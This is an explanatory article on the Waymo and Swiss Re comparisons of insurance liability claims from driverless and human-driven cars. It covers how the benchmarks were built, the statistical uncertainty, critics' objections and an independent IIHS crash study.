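# The Waymo and Swiss Re study of insurance claims from driverless cars

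## What liability claims measure, and the first study of 2023

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. Since 2022 it has worked with Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, to compare insurance claims from its driving with those from human driving in the same places. They published a first comparison in September 2023. A larger one, covering 25.3 million driverless miles, followed in December 2024. In it, property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims 92% lower than those of human drivers.

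Waymo's service was small when this work began. The 2023 comparison drew on 3.87 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged over 270 million, about seventy times as many. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 US cities with Waymo service in October 2026 and cited the company's figure of more than 400,000 rides a week for February. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported state data showing that the cars completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September.

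A reinsurer insures insurance companies, which pass on part of their risk and premiums so that a very large claim or a bad year does not ruin them. To price that cover, a reinsurer needs to know how often ordinary drivers cause harm and how much the harm costs. Swiss Re could therefore supply the data on human drivers for the comparison, and Waymo the data on driverless cars.

### From collision to payment

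The comparison uses third-party liability claims, which are requests for an insurer to pay for harm that an insured driver or operator allegedly caused to someone else. California and Arizona both require drivers to carry insurance against such claims.

Suppose a car drifts out of its lane in Phoenix and scrapes a sedan. The sedan's driver reports the collision to the other car's insurer and asks for the cost of a new door. The insurer opens a claim, and an adjuster gathers photographs, statements and perhaps a police report, then assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. The insurer also sets a reserve, its estimate of what the claim will finally cost, and revises it as it learns more. If the adjuster holds the driver who drifted responsible, the insurer pays the claim and closes it; otherwise it closes the claim without paying.

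The damage to the sedan's door leads to a property damage claim. If the driver has a stiff neck the next morning and sees a doctor, the insurer also opens a bodily injury claim for medical and other expenses, and handles the two claims separately. A garage can estimate the cost of the door repair within days, but treatment may last months, and the injured person may hire a lawyer before anyone agrees on a sum. Insurers therefore treat recent totals as provisional. They use the term "claim development" for the change in the number and cost of known claims as late ones arrive and open ones settle.

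*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023), the first of the joint studies, counted a collision like this one under both headings. It measured claim frequency, the number of claims per million miles, and left out claim severity, the average cost of a claim. It also did not grade injuries, because insurers' data show what an injury cost but not how serious it was, so a bruised wrist and a death each add one to the bodily injury count.

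A count of liability claims measures how often insurers hold a driver or operator responsible for harm to others. If another driver rear-ends a Waymo car at a red light, the crash will normally add nothing to Waymo's count. The count therefore doesn't measure how often the cars crash, or what they cost to insure, which also depends on how severe the claims are. Waymo (2023) drew part of this distinction when it presented a different study that counted all of the company's crashes regardless of fault.

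### Why the authors did not simply count crashes

Companies and private motorists report crashes under very different rules, so their crash counts are hard to compare, even though counting crashes seems more direct than counting claims. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles regardless of fault. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) explains that, besides serious crashes, companies had to report all others involving injury or property damage every month.

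NHTSA's current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A company must act on notice of a crash from any source, including press articles and customer complaints, even if it has not verified the facts. Fines run up to $27,874 per violation per day. A motorist who backs into a bollard faces no such requirements or fines and may not tell anyone.

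NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in June 2025. A minor crash now needs a report only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another vehicle hitting a driverless car, with damage under $1,000 and no serious consequences. Companies had to report such a crash under the earlier order but no longer do. The change reduces the mismatch with human drivers but does not remove it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects that is not currently designed for normalized comparisons. NHTSA also warns that some of its charts add up to more than the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same one.

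An economic analysis from 2018, *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, shows how the mismatch can distort a result. It used a Waymo record of 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles between 2010 and 2016, all with a person behind the wheel ready to take over. The other driver was at fault in all 14. Based on reported crashes alone, the automated cars were 1.30 times more likely to have a minor crash, but that comparison included every Waymo crash and left out many human ones.

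Di Lillo and colleagues argued that claims avoid much of this trouble. Police data lean towards severe crashes and follow no common standard, while a log of every contact includes bumps with no bearing on safety. Claims fall between the two, because somebody has to think the harm is worth seeking money for, whether a person or a computer was driving. They also cited research in which insurers' records contained more injuries than police reports did, including injuries that involved no collision. Their argument depends on people being about as willing to claim against a taxi company as against a private motorist, which is plausible, but they did not test it in the paper.

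Claims also suit a study of this kind because an adjuster has already judged who was responsible, which researchers working from crash reports have to work out for themselves. Di Lillo and colleagues noted in a footnote that liability in insurance is distinct from the legal concept of fault. An adjuster decides what share of the harm an insurer should cover, and a court might see the same collision differently. They assumed that the insured party had contributed to a collision whenever the claim ended, or seemed likely to end, in a liability payment. A claim that an insurer pays on 20% responsibility therefore counts the same as one it pays on 100%. They called this assumption conservative. It applies to the human drivers as well as to Waymo, so it does not obviously favour either.

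### What each company wanted

Waymo and Swiss Re announced their research collaboration in September 2022. Swiss Re wanted a basis for pricing and designing cover for driverless cars, and eventually an industry-wide standard for assessing them. Motor insurers set premiums largely by facts about the driver, such as age and driving record. *Swiss Re collaborates with Waymo to study autonomous vehicles* (Wells, 2022) reported that the reinsurer expected these to become negligible once the vehicle did the driving. Insurers also had very few claims from which to estimate the new risk. The work mattered to insurers because motor insurance is their industry's largest pool of risk, as Swiss Re executive Pranav Pasricha pointed out.

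Waymo wanted evidence, as well as insurance models that would speed up the deployment of its cars. In its announcement, it said it hoped the work would improve its own safety methods and give the public "a new, more intuitive lens" on the technology. Tilia Gode, its head of risk and insurance, expected safer cars to produce fewer claims, leaving existing actuarial models short of data. The company also predicted that traditional actuarial analysis would not work with so few collisions because it is retrospective. However, the study the partners published a year later was a retrospective count of claims per mile.

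### The 2023 comparison

Six people wrote the paper, three from each company. The journal *Heliyon* published a later version, *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), in July 2024. It includes a declaration that the authors had no known competing financial interests, which is surprising because half of them worked for Waymo, whose cars they were assessing.

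The human baseline came from Swiss Re's records for 2016 to 2021, with over 600,000 claims and over 125 billion miles of driving. For the comparison the authors used vehicles registered to addresses in the zip codes where Waymo operated. Insurers measure exposure in time, one car insured for one year, while Waymo measures it in miles, so the authors had to convert:

claim frequency = claims ÷ (insured vehicle-years × average miles per vehicle per year)

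The researchers estimated human drivers' mileage from federal traffic counts and vehicle registrations. They used statewide figures, which gave more miles per car than urban ones, because higher mileage lowers the human claim rate and makes it harder for Waymo to beat. They then calculated rates for San Francisco and Phoenix separately and averaged them, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city. For a car driven 12,000 miles a year, a rate of 3.26 property damage claims per million miles is about one claim every 26 years.

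The authors acknowledged a weakness in the claims data, which do not show where a crash happened. The human figures therefore include freeway driving, which Waymo largely avoided at the time. The authors thought this might make the human baseline too low, if anything, and expected the effect to be negligible.

Waymo's data ran from January 2018 to 1 August 2023 and covered three ways of operating the cars. All rates below are claims per million miles, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These are ranges computed by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.

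| Who was driving | Miles | Bodily injury: Waymo | Bodily injury: baseline | Property damage: Waymo | Property damage: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, driver's seat empty | 3,868,506 | 0.00 (0.00–0.95) | 1.11 (1.10–1.12) | 0.78 (0.16–2.27) | 3.26 (3.24–3.27) |
| Software, supervised by a specialist | 35,228,320 | 0.09 (0.02–0.25) | 1.09 (1.08–1.09) | 0.17 (0.06–0.37) | 3.17 (3.16–3.18) |
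| Trained staff, driving manually | 14,436,298 | 0.55 (0.24–1.09) | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) | 2.22 (1.52–3.13) | 3.34 (3.33–3.36) |

The baselines differ slightly from row to row because Waymo split its miles between the two cities differently in each mode. Di Lillo and colleagues called a difference significant when Waymo's interval and the baseline's did not overlap.

On driverless miles, property damage claims were 76% below the baseline and there were no injury claims. These rates are based on few events. The property damage rate of 0.78 claims per million miles amounts to three claims over 3.87 million miles, while the baseline implies about thirteen. For injuries, the baseline implies 4.3 claims. If the cars had matched that rate, the chance of seeing none would have been e^(−4.3), or about 1.4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the zero. But the data don't support Waymo's announcement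 that its technology had "completely eliminated" bodily injury claims. The confidence interval for the injury rate extends to 0.95 claims per million miles, only 14% below the baseline. A single injury claim would have raised that upper limit to about 1.44, and the result would have failed the study's test. The researchers accepted that more claims might still arrive, though they thought late ones less likely for a fleet that detects its own collisions promptly.

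The supervised miles give a much firmer number, as the authors noted. By the same arithmetic, they produced three injury claims and six property damage claims, against roughly 38 and 112 at the baseline rates. A specialist sat in the driver's seat and could take over at any moment, so these results measure the software together with an attentive specialist, and any crash the specialist prevented produced no claim. The authors counted a collision under this mode if the software had been engaged at any point in the five seconds before impact, even where the human's manoeuvre may have led to the crash. They also pooled the supervised and driverless miles and reported reductions of 93% for both kinds of claim, but a specialist was in the driver's seat for nine-tenths of that distance.

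### Trained drivers in Waymo's cars

Waymo's specialists drove the cars manually for 14.4 million miles, with the software disengaged, to collect data. Their property damage claims were 34% below the baseline, which was statistically significant. Their injury claims were 45% below it, but the confidence intervals overlap, so chance could account for the difference. Waymo's announcement gave only the driverless results. Insurance Journal reported the manual results to the trade in *New Study Says Autonomous Vehicles Significantly Reduce BI/PD Claims*.

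Property damage claims were therefore about a third below the baseline even with no software driving. The drivers were trained employees working under strict safety guidelines, while the baseline covers all insured drivers, including inexperienced and drunk ones. A company may also maintain its cars better than private owners do, and it decides where and when they go. The paper does not separate the effects of these factors. Driverless cars still benefit from the maintenance and the choice of routes but not from the staff training, so only some of the 34% reduction should carry over to them. Even if all of it did, it would account for about 1.1 of the 2.5 property damage claims per million miles that separate the driverless cars from their baseline.

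The driverless miles are too few to show whether the software accounts for the rest of the difference, because their interval for property damage (0.16 to 2.27) overlaps the one for manual driving (1.52 to 3.13). The supervised miles are better evidence. In those, a trained specialist sat in the driver's seat, as in manual driving, but the software drove, and the interval of 0.06 to 0.37 is far below the manual one. This comparison is also imperfect, since the study did not match the two sets of miles by street or time of day, and a drive to collect data may follow different roads from a drive to test the software.

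The study compared Waymo with ordinary motorists because they are the people likely to take a Waymo instead of driving themselves. That baseline is sensible for judging what happens when a driverless ride replaces a private car trip. The 14.4 million manual miles are a more useful comparison for finding out how much of the difference the software makes.

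## How the 25.3-million-mile comparison was made and what it found

In the second study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared 25.3 million driverless miles with human driving. That was about six and a half times the driverless mileage in the first study. They also added a stricter benchmark limited to recent cars. Four of the six authors worked for Waymo, one more than in the first study.

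The 25.3 million miles include the 3.87 million from the first study, which covered the period up to 1 August 2023. NBC Bay Area reported that the full data run from 2018 to the end of July 2024. The second study therefore extends the first rather than being a separate test, but about 85% of its miles were new, and Waymo drove them within a single year.

### The two human benchmarks

Swiss Re supplied more than 500,000 human-driver claims from 2017 to 2022, from over 200 billion miles of driving. At 12,000 miles a year each, about 17 million cars would cover that distance in one year.

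To build the overall benchmark, the authors again kept only private cars registered in the zip codes Waymo served, because traffic, roads and collision risk differ from place to place. Waymo advises against using a national average in crash comparisons for the same reason.

The researchers then converted insured years into miles, as they had in the first study. For example, if 100 cars each drive 12,000 miles in a year and produce 3.7 property damage claims, they cover 1.2 million miles in total. Their claim frequency is 3.7 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.08 claims per million miles. These inputs are illustrative, but the result matches the overall benchmark for property damage.

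Finally, they again weighted the cities' human rates by Waymo's mileage: 67.4% for Phoenix, 28.2% for San Francisco, 4.3% for Los Angeles and 0.1% for Austin. Waymo's own rate is all its claims divided by all its miles, so it mostly reflects driving in Phoenix, and the human rate must weight the cities the same way to be comparable. For example, if human drivers made 2.7 claims per million miles in one city and 4.0 in another, the simple average would be 3.35. For a fleet that drove 70% of its miles in the first city, the right figure would be 0.7 × 2.7 + 0.3 × 4.0, or 3.09. Using the simple average would make the fleet look better than it was.

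The study covers four cities, but over 95% of the miles come from two of them. Los Angeles contributed about 1.1 million miles and Austin only about 25,000. Human drivers at the average rate would be expected to produce 0.08 property damage claims over 25,000 miles, so we could conclude almost nothing from an absence of claims in Austin.

Using claims also avoids a mistake that Waymo warns about in crash comparisons. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, that counts as one crash in 200 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with somebody outside its fleet, the fleet has one crash in 100 miles and seems twice as dangerous, even though every car in the example crashed once per 100 miles. An insurer assigns each liability claim to a particular insured driver or operator, so the claims and the miles always belong to the same cars.

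The overall benchmark includes many old cars, so Waymo could beat it partly because its own cars are newer. The authors therefore calculated a second benchmark from cars of model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), the company's announcement of the results, lists the safety technology typical of such cars, including automated emergency braking, lane keeping assistance and blind spot warning. The authors selected the cars by model year, so some will have lacked some of these features.

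Drivers of the newer cars made about a fifth fewer claims per mile than drivers overall, for both property damage and bodily injury. Technology probably explains part of this. By Waymo's figures, automated emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and those make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one crash in eight. But people who drive newer cars also tend to be older and more experienced, and would probably make fewer claims in any car. The newer-car benchmark mixes the two effects, so it cannot be used to measure how much the technology helps a given driver. This matters little for the comparison with Waymo, because both effects lower the benchmark's claim rate and make it harder to beat.

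### Which of Waymo's claims counted

The study counted claims from miles driven up to 31 July 2024 and used the status of each claim on 30 November 2024. The four-month gap gave people some time to report collisions from the last weeks of driving. As in the first study, a claim counted if an insurer had paid it or seemed likely to.

The study excluded events in which the Waymo car did not touch a person or object. If a cyclist fell while swerving around a stopped Waymo, for instance, a resulting claim would not have counted. The study therefore measures responsibility for collisions, which is narrower than responsibility for all harm.

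The authors needed a separate rule for passengers because Waymo has bought extra insurance for them. Waymo says this insurance pays a rider's reasonable medical expenses directly, with no deductible, for treatment within three years of an accident. An injured rider may therefore get medical bills paid without making a liability claim. The authors counted a passenger's medical payment only when it was tied to a liability claim. Counting every payment would have included riders hurt when another driver hit the car, while ignoring them all could have missed injuries for which Waymo was responsible.

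Waymo's cars have no driver who could be hurt, but this gives Waymo less of an advantage in a comparison of liability claims than in a count of all injuries. Human drivers who cause a crash and hurt themselves cannot claim against their own liability insurance, so the benchmark leaves those injuries out.

Even with these rules, a payment is only an approximate sign of responsibility. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and a co-author of the study, told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay for many reasons besides responsibility. An insurer may settle a weak claim because disputing it would cost more. Gode still considered claims "a very, very good metric". The human figures have the same flaw, so it would distort the comparison only if insurers settled weak claims more readily for Waymo than for human drivers, or the reverse.

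### Nine property damage claims and two injury claims

Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. The table compares these counts with the number of claims human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are calculated from Waymo's counts and treat the human benchmarks as exact.

| | Waymo's claims | Expected: overall benchmark | Reduction | Expected: newer-car benchmark | Reduction |
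|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 (4.1–17.1) | 78 | 88% (78–95%) | 63 | 86% (73–93%) |
| Bodily injury | 2 (0.24–7.2) | 26 | 92% (72–99%) | 21 | 90% (66–99%) |

Waymo's property damage rate was 0.36 claims per million miles, or one claim every 2.8 million miles. At that rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would go over 230 years between claims, compared with about 27 years at the overall benchmark rate.

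Two injury claims may seem too few to support any conclusion, but the 26 expected claims matter as well. Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. Suppose that cars as safe as Waymo's would produce λ injury claims on average over 25.3 million miles. The actual number would vary by luck, and the probability of exactly k claims would be

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

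The upper end of the confidence interval is the value of λ at which two or fewer claims would occur only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 7.2

The lower end is the value at which two or more claims would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.24

Waymo's cars might therefore average one injury claim in 100 million miles, or they might average one in 3.5 million and have been lucky during the study. Even the higher rate would mean 7.2 claims against 26 for human drivers, a reduction of about 72%. For property damage, the same method gives an upper limit of 17.1 claims against 78, a reduction of about 78%. The headline reductions of 92% and 88% are less precise than they look, but even the cautious estimates are large.

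Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the Waymo data. Waymo illustrates this with an exam that 300 out of 1,000 students fail. In a class of 20, six failures would be normal. A single failure would be enough to show that the class differed from the rest, but ten would not. Adding more students from other schools would barely change either conclusion. Similarly, a few billion extra human-driven miles would hardly narrow the intervals in the table, while more driverless miles would narrow them a great deal.

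The whole difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If Waymo's cars had matched the overall benchmark, the probability of two or fewer injury claims would have been about two in a billion. If they had matched the newer-car benchmark, it would have been about one in five million. The corresponding probability in the first study was 1.4%.

The larger sample also makes the result less sensitive to late claims. Injured people in Arizona and California generally have two years to sue, and Waymo had driven most of these miles in the 16 months before the claims were valued. One late injury claim would have undone the first study's injury result, but here the count would have to rise from two to about 17 before Waymo's confidence interval reached the overall benchmark, or to about 13 for the newer-car benchmark. A few late claims would lower the 92% figure but would not change the conclusion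 that Waymo's rate was lower.

### What the extra miles add to the first study

The new data suggest that the software is better at avoiding property damage claims than Waymo's trained staff driving manually. In the first study, the intervals for the two groups overlapped. With 25.3 million miles, the driverless interval is 0.16 to 0.68 claims per million miles, well below the staff's 1.52 to 3.13. Maintenance and choice of vehicle are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, although the manual miles came from an earlier period and perhaps from different roads. For injury claims, the driverless interval of 0.01 to 0.29 still slightly overlaps the staff's 0.24 to 1.09.

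The evidence that the driverless cars improved between the two studies is much weaker. Di Lillo and colleagues referred in their abstract to a "substantial safety improvement" over the earlier study, and the reduction in property damage claims rose from 76% to 88%. But the first result rested on three claims. If those three are among the nine in the later study, Waymo had six more over the following 21.4 million miles, and its rate fell from 0.78 to 0.28 per million miles. Even if the cars had not improved, a split at least that favourable to the later miles would occur about one time in seven. Injury claims went from zero to two, which is also compatible with no change.

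Waymo also concluded in its announcement that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its cars' collisions. This conclusion requires a count of all collisions as well as the claims, because nine property damage claims would be a small share of several hundred collisions but a large share of a dozen. Waymo takes that count from its separate crash data.

### Open claims and the lack of an update

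Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results in December 2024. The published figure already includes them, so it will stand if insurers pay both. If insurers close both without payment, the count will fall to zero, and the interval will imply a reduction of at least 86% against the overall benchmark. As of late November 2026, Waymo's safety page did not give the outcome of either claim.

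Waymo said when it announced the study that it had submitted the paper to a scientific journal. Nearly two years later, it still describes the study as under peer review. The first study was published in *Heliyon* about ten months after its release. Waymo may not have updated that description, but it does not name a journal in its research listing for the paper either.

Waymo and Swiss Re do not appear to have published a later edition. The safety page cites none, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a June paper on insurance pricing, still relies on the 25.3-million-mile results. The lack of an update is surprising because the two companies presented their method as a framework for ongoing assessment, and Waymo's driverless mileage has since grown more than tenfold.

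An update covering 270 million miles could be far more precise. Over that distance, the overall benchmark implies about 277 injury claims. If Waymo's rate had stayed the same, it would have had about 21, and the interval for the reduction would narrow from 72–99% to roughly 88–95%. An update would also show whether the result holds in the cities Waymo has entered since July 2024, which the published figures don't include.

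## Objections to the comparison, the authors' replies and independent checks

Few critics have written about the insurance study itself. Chen and Shladover (2024) made two criticisms of the first version in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. Other sceptics mostly discuss Waymo's record as a whole. Zipper (2026) collected many of their doubts in a Bloomberg feature, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The feature does not mention the work with Swiss Re, but some of the doubts apply to any comparison per mile. The remaining weaknesses come from a close reading of the two papers, not from published criticism.

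### Causing a crash and being in one

NBC Bay Area noted that Waymo reported 241 collisions over the 25.3 million miles. The nine property damage claims and two injury claims came from at most 11 of those collisions, or under 5%. This fits Waymo's statement that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions, but does not prove it, because many were probably too minor for anyone to file a claim, whoever was to blame. In Waymo's current data, 41% of collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

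Injury crashes allow a fairer comparison. Waymo reported 28, and human drivers would have had about 97 over the same distance, so Waymo had 71% fewer injury crashes, compared with 92% fewer injury claims. The overall benchmark implies 26 injury claims from those 97 human crashes, or about 27 per 100. At that rate, Waymo's 28 crashes would have led to seven or eight claims instead of two. Insurers therefore seem to have held Waymo responsible for a smaller share of its injury crashes. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that Waymo had fewer crashes, because it depends on two claims and combines figures from different sources.

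Waymo described claims as "a proxy for at-fault collisions" when it announced the study, and it publishes crash involvement separately. This answers the objection adequately if readers don't take the 92% as a reduction in injuries. The better figure for the reduction in the chance of an injury crash involving a Waymo, whoever causes it, is 71%.

Driverless cars could also provoke crashes for which other drivers are blamed, for instance by braking so sharply that the driver behind runs into them. The evidence is against this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of crash reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which motor insurers fund, found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven vehicles.

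### Human mileage and the choice of roads

Swiss Re knows how many cars are in its data but not how far people drove them. Chen and Shladover warned that the estimated mileage "may be inaccurate". The warning is fair because the human benchmark is the number of claims divided by that mileage. If people drove 20% more than the researchers assumed, the true human claim rate would be a sixth lower than the benchmark.

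The studies used statewide mileage to err on the side of human drivers. The larger study put its margin for error at 49%, though its published intervals seem to allow more. The result easiest to overturn is the one for injury claims against the newer-car benchmark, where human drivers would have had 21 claims and the upper limit for Waymo is 7.2. The benchmark would have to be almost three times too high to erase that difference, which means that a car assumed to travel 12,000 miles a year would have to travel about 35,000. Mileage errors could shift the headline figures by a few points, but they could hardly reverse the result.

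Chen and Shladover also objected that San Francisco and Phoenix are very different cities, and that pooling them hides any difference in their results. The larger study pools four cities, so the objection applies to it too. But it had only two injury claims, so a breakdown by city would have shown very little.

The benchmark also includes residents' driving on freeways, which Waymo largely avoided. Di Lillo and colleagues expected this to matter little, because insurers find that most claims arise close to home. If anything, including freeways should make the benchmark harder to beat, since they typically have fewer crashes per mile.

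The authors supported this view with a finding by Waymo's researchers that matching human driving to Waymo's routes would raise benchmark crash rates by 14% to 38%. If claims rose in proportion, the 26 expected injury claims would become 30 to 36, and the reduction would go from 92% to 93% or 94%. The correction comes from Waymo and concerns crashes, not claims, but the 92% reduction was calculated without it.

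However, part of the reduction in injury claims could come from slower roads rather than the driving, since people are less likely to be hurt at low speed. TechSpot reported that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was under 25 mph, compared with 8% for human drivers. Speed matters less for property damage, because slow crashes can still damage cars.

TechSpot also objected that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo replies that its comparisons measure the effect on existing traffic, which includes such drivers. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The closest substitute in the insurance work is manual driving by Waymo's trained staff, who had about a third fewer property damage claims than ordinary motorists.

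### Taxis and empty miles

Waymo runs a taxi service, but the study compares it with private cars. The company says no public data would support a similar comparison with taxis or ride-hailing across a wide range of outcomes. Chen and Shladover made a limited comparison using Uber's 2020 reports to a California regulator. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than Uber's drivers, while driverless cars from Cruise, a rival that has since closed, crashed more often. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small for a conclusion about safety. They could not extend the comparison to the following year because Uber and Lyft heavily redacted their reports for that year.

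Taxis also drive without passengers. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is empty. He assumed an average of 0.5 people in a robotaxi and 1.5 in an ordinary taxi, so he expected a third as much harm to occupants. Crash data support the general point. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that somebody was hurt in 44% of driverless crashes with passengers and 14% of those without.

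This is a serious problem for counts of injuries but a small one for liability claims. The extra person in an ordinary taxi is the driver, who cannot claim against their own liability insurance. Excluding the driver, both kinds of taxi carry an average of 0.5 people who could claim, according to Koopman's figures.

A private car mostly drives when somebody wants to go somewhere, while a Waymo must also drive empty to its next passenger. If half of Waymo's 25.3 million miles were empty, human drivers could have provided the same passenger travel in half the distance. They would have had about 39 property damage claims and 13 injury claims over that distance, so Waymo's reductions would be 77% and 85%. These figures better estimate the effect of replacing a private trip with a Waymo ride, but they assume that California's share of empty miles also applied in Phoenix, where Waymo did most of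 its driving.

### Late claims and unpaid claims

Waymo's claims had much less time to develop than those involving human drivers. About 85% of its miles came from the study's final year, and a typical collision from that year was less than ten months old when the authors valued the claims. They expected few late claims because Waymo's cars detect collisions promptly, but Waymo can detect a collision without knowing whether somebody will hire a lawyer a year later.

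If half of the injury claims had not yet been filed, Waymo would eventually have four against an expected 26, a reduction of 85%, with a lower 95% confidence bound of about 61%.

Another doubt concerns which claims were counted. According to the larger study, the human benchmark included all third-party claims, but Waymo's claims counted only if an insurer had paid them or was likely to. Taken literally, this would make the comparison unfair to human drivers, because insurers close some claims without paying.

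The authors probably excluded unpaid claims from both Waymo's count and the benchmark. In the 2023 paper, Di Lillo and colleagues stated the payment rule for "the policyholder", a term that fits an insured motorist as well as Waymo. Neither paper confirms this outright. If the benchmark did include unpaid claims, and they made up a third of it, the true reductions would be about 83% for property damage and 88% for bodily injury. The injury result would remain statistically significant against the newer-car benchmark unless unpaid claims made up about two-thirds of that benchmark.

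### Who supplied the data

Waymo employs four of the larger study's six authors and supplied the data on its own claims and mileage. The 2023 paper credits a claims expert with ensuring the data were accurate and a senior pricing actuary with challenging the analysis, but mentions no outside audit.

Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of driverless safety and that researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download Waymo's crash records. The newsletter Understanding AI regularly reviews those records and has occasionally found errors. The reply is a good answer for crashes, but insurance claims have no public register, so outsiders cannot repeat the study's count of nine property damage claims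 and two bodily injury claims.

They can still use the crash reports to judge how large an error would have to be to change the result. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury, and it reported 28. Insurers would have had to accept injury claims from about 13 of those crashes, eleven more than the study counted, before the difference from newer cars stopped being statistically significant. Waymo might have misjudged one or two open claims, but it could hardly have overlooked eleven, because each would have involved an injured person seeking payment.

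### Software updates and remote staff

Liu and Koopman doubted that miles driven with old software should count as evidence that a new version is safe. Koopman proposed that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, said that every major update goes through rigorous testing and review. The insurance study spans six years, but most of its miles come from one of them, which reduces the problem. That year ended in July 2024, however, and a good record then does not guarantee that software released since performs as well.

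Missy Cummings of George Mason University has argued that safety claims need to include information about the remote staff who help the cars. The study covers their work in that any insurance claim arising from a remote worker's mistake would count against Waymo, but it cannot show how the cars would perform if each worker had to look after more of them.

### Deaths

The study covers enough miles to compare insurance claims but not deaths, so critics who say that Waymo has driven too little for any comparison are only partly right. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death, so at the national rate the study's 25.3 million miles would bring about 0.3 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 73% chance of driving that far without a death.

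Later mileage has not settled the question. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that included a stopped Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the rider. Zipper calculated deaths per mile and found a higher rate for Waymo than for average American drivers. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, called this method "the most accurate measure of safety that we have".

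The Argument objected that this calculation counts each death entirely against Waymo, while the national figure spreads a death over the miles of every vehicle involved. Human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, and Waymo was involved in one per 64 million. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles. Based on the same two crashes, Waymo's record is about a quarter worse than human drivers', slightly better, or more than three times better, depending on the method. Victor accepts that Waymo has driven too few miles to support a conclusion about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman estimates that this will take around 2 billion miles.

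### The IIHS study

IIHS published an independent check on crash involvement in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers made company reports comparable with police records. They took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies.

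The researchers then read the accounts of these crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They assumed a report if an airbag had deployed, but not if somebody complained of pain and left the scene. They judged that only 22% of the crashes would have been reported. Waymo had 89 of these, 64 of them during about 50 million miles of driverless operation.

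Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over those miles, based on their rate in the same places and years. Waymo had 64, a rate 68% lower, with a range of roughly 59% to 75% after allowing for chance. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The human figures include only crashes that the police recorded, and people fail to report about half of all crashes, so the comparison probably understates the difference in Waymo's favor.

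The filter still depends on judgement. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to the same kind of reports, and 26.8% of crashes passed, compared with 21.6% under the IIHS filter. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, it would be about 79 crashes, and the reduction would be 60%. Companies also write the accounts themselves and sometimes omit important facts. Jang's model classified 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag as ones where nobody would have called the police, because the account did not mention the airbag.

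The IIHS analysis is more independent of Waymo than the insurance study is, but not completely. IIHS relied on Waymo for the driverless mileage, and Waymo's safety page quotes the IIHS chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". The IIHS data also include most of the miles in the insurance study, so the analysis is a second measurement of much the same driving by a different method.

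The results by city vary widely. The table gives them beside Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, which cover a longer period.

| | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS, 2021–2024 | Injury crashes, Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
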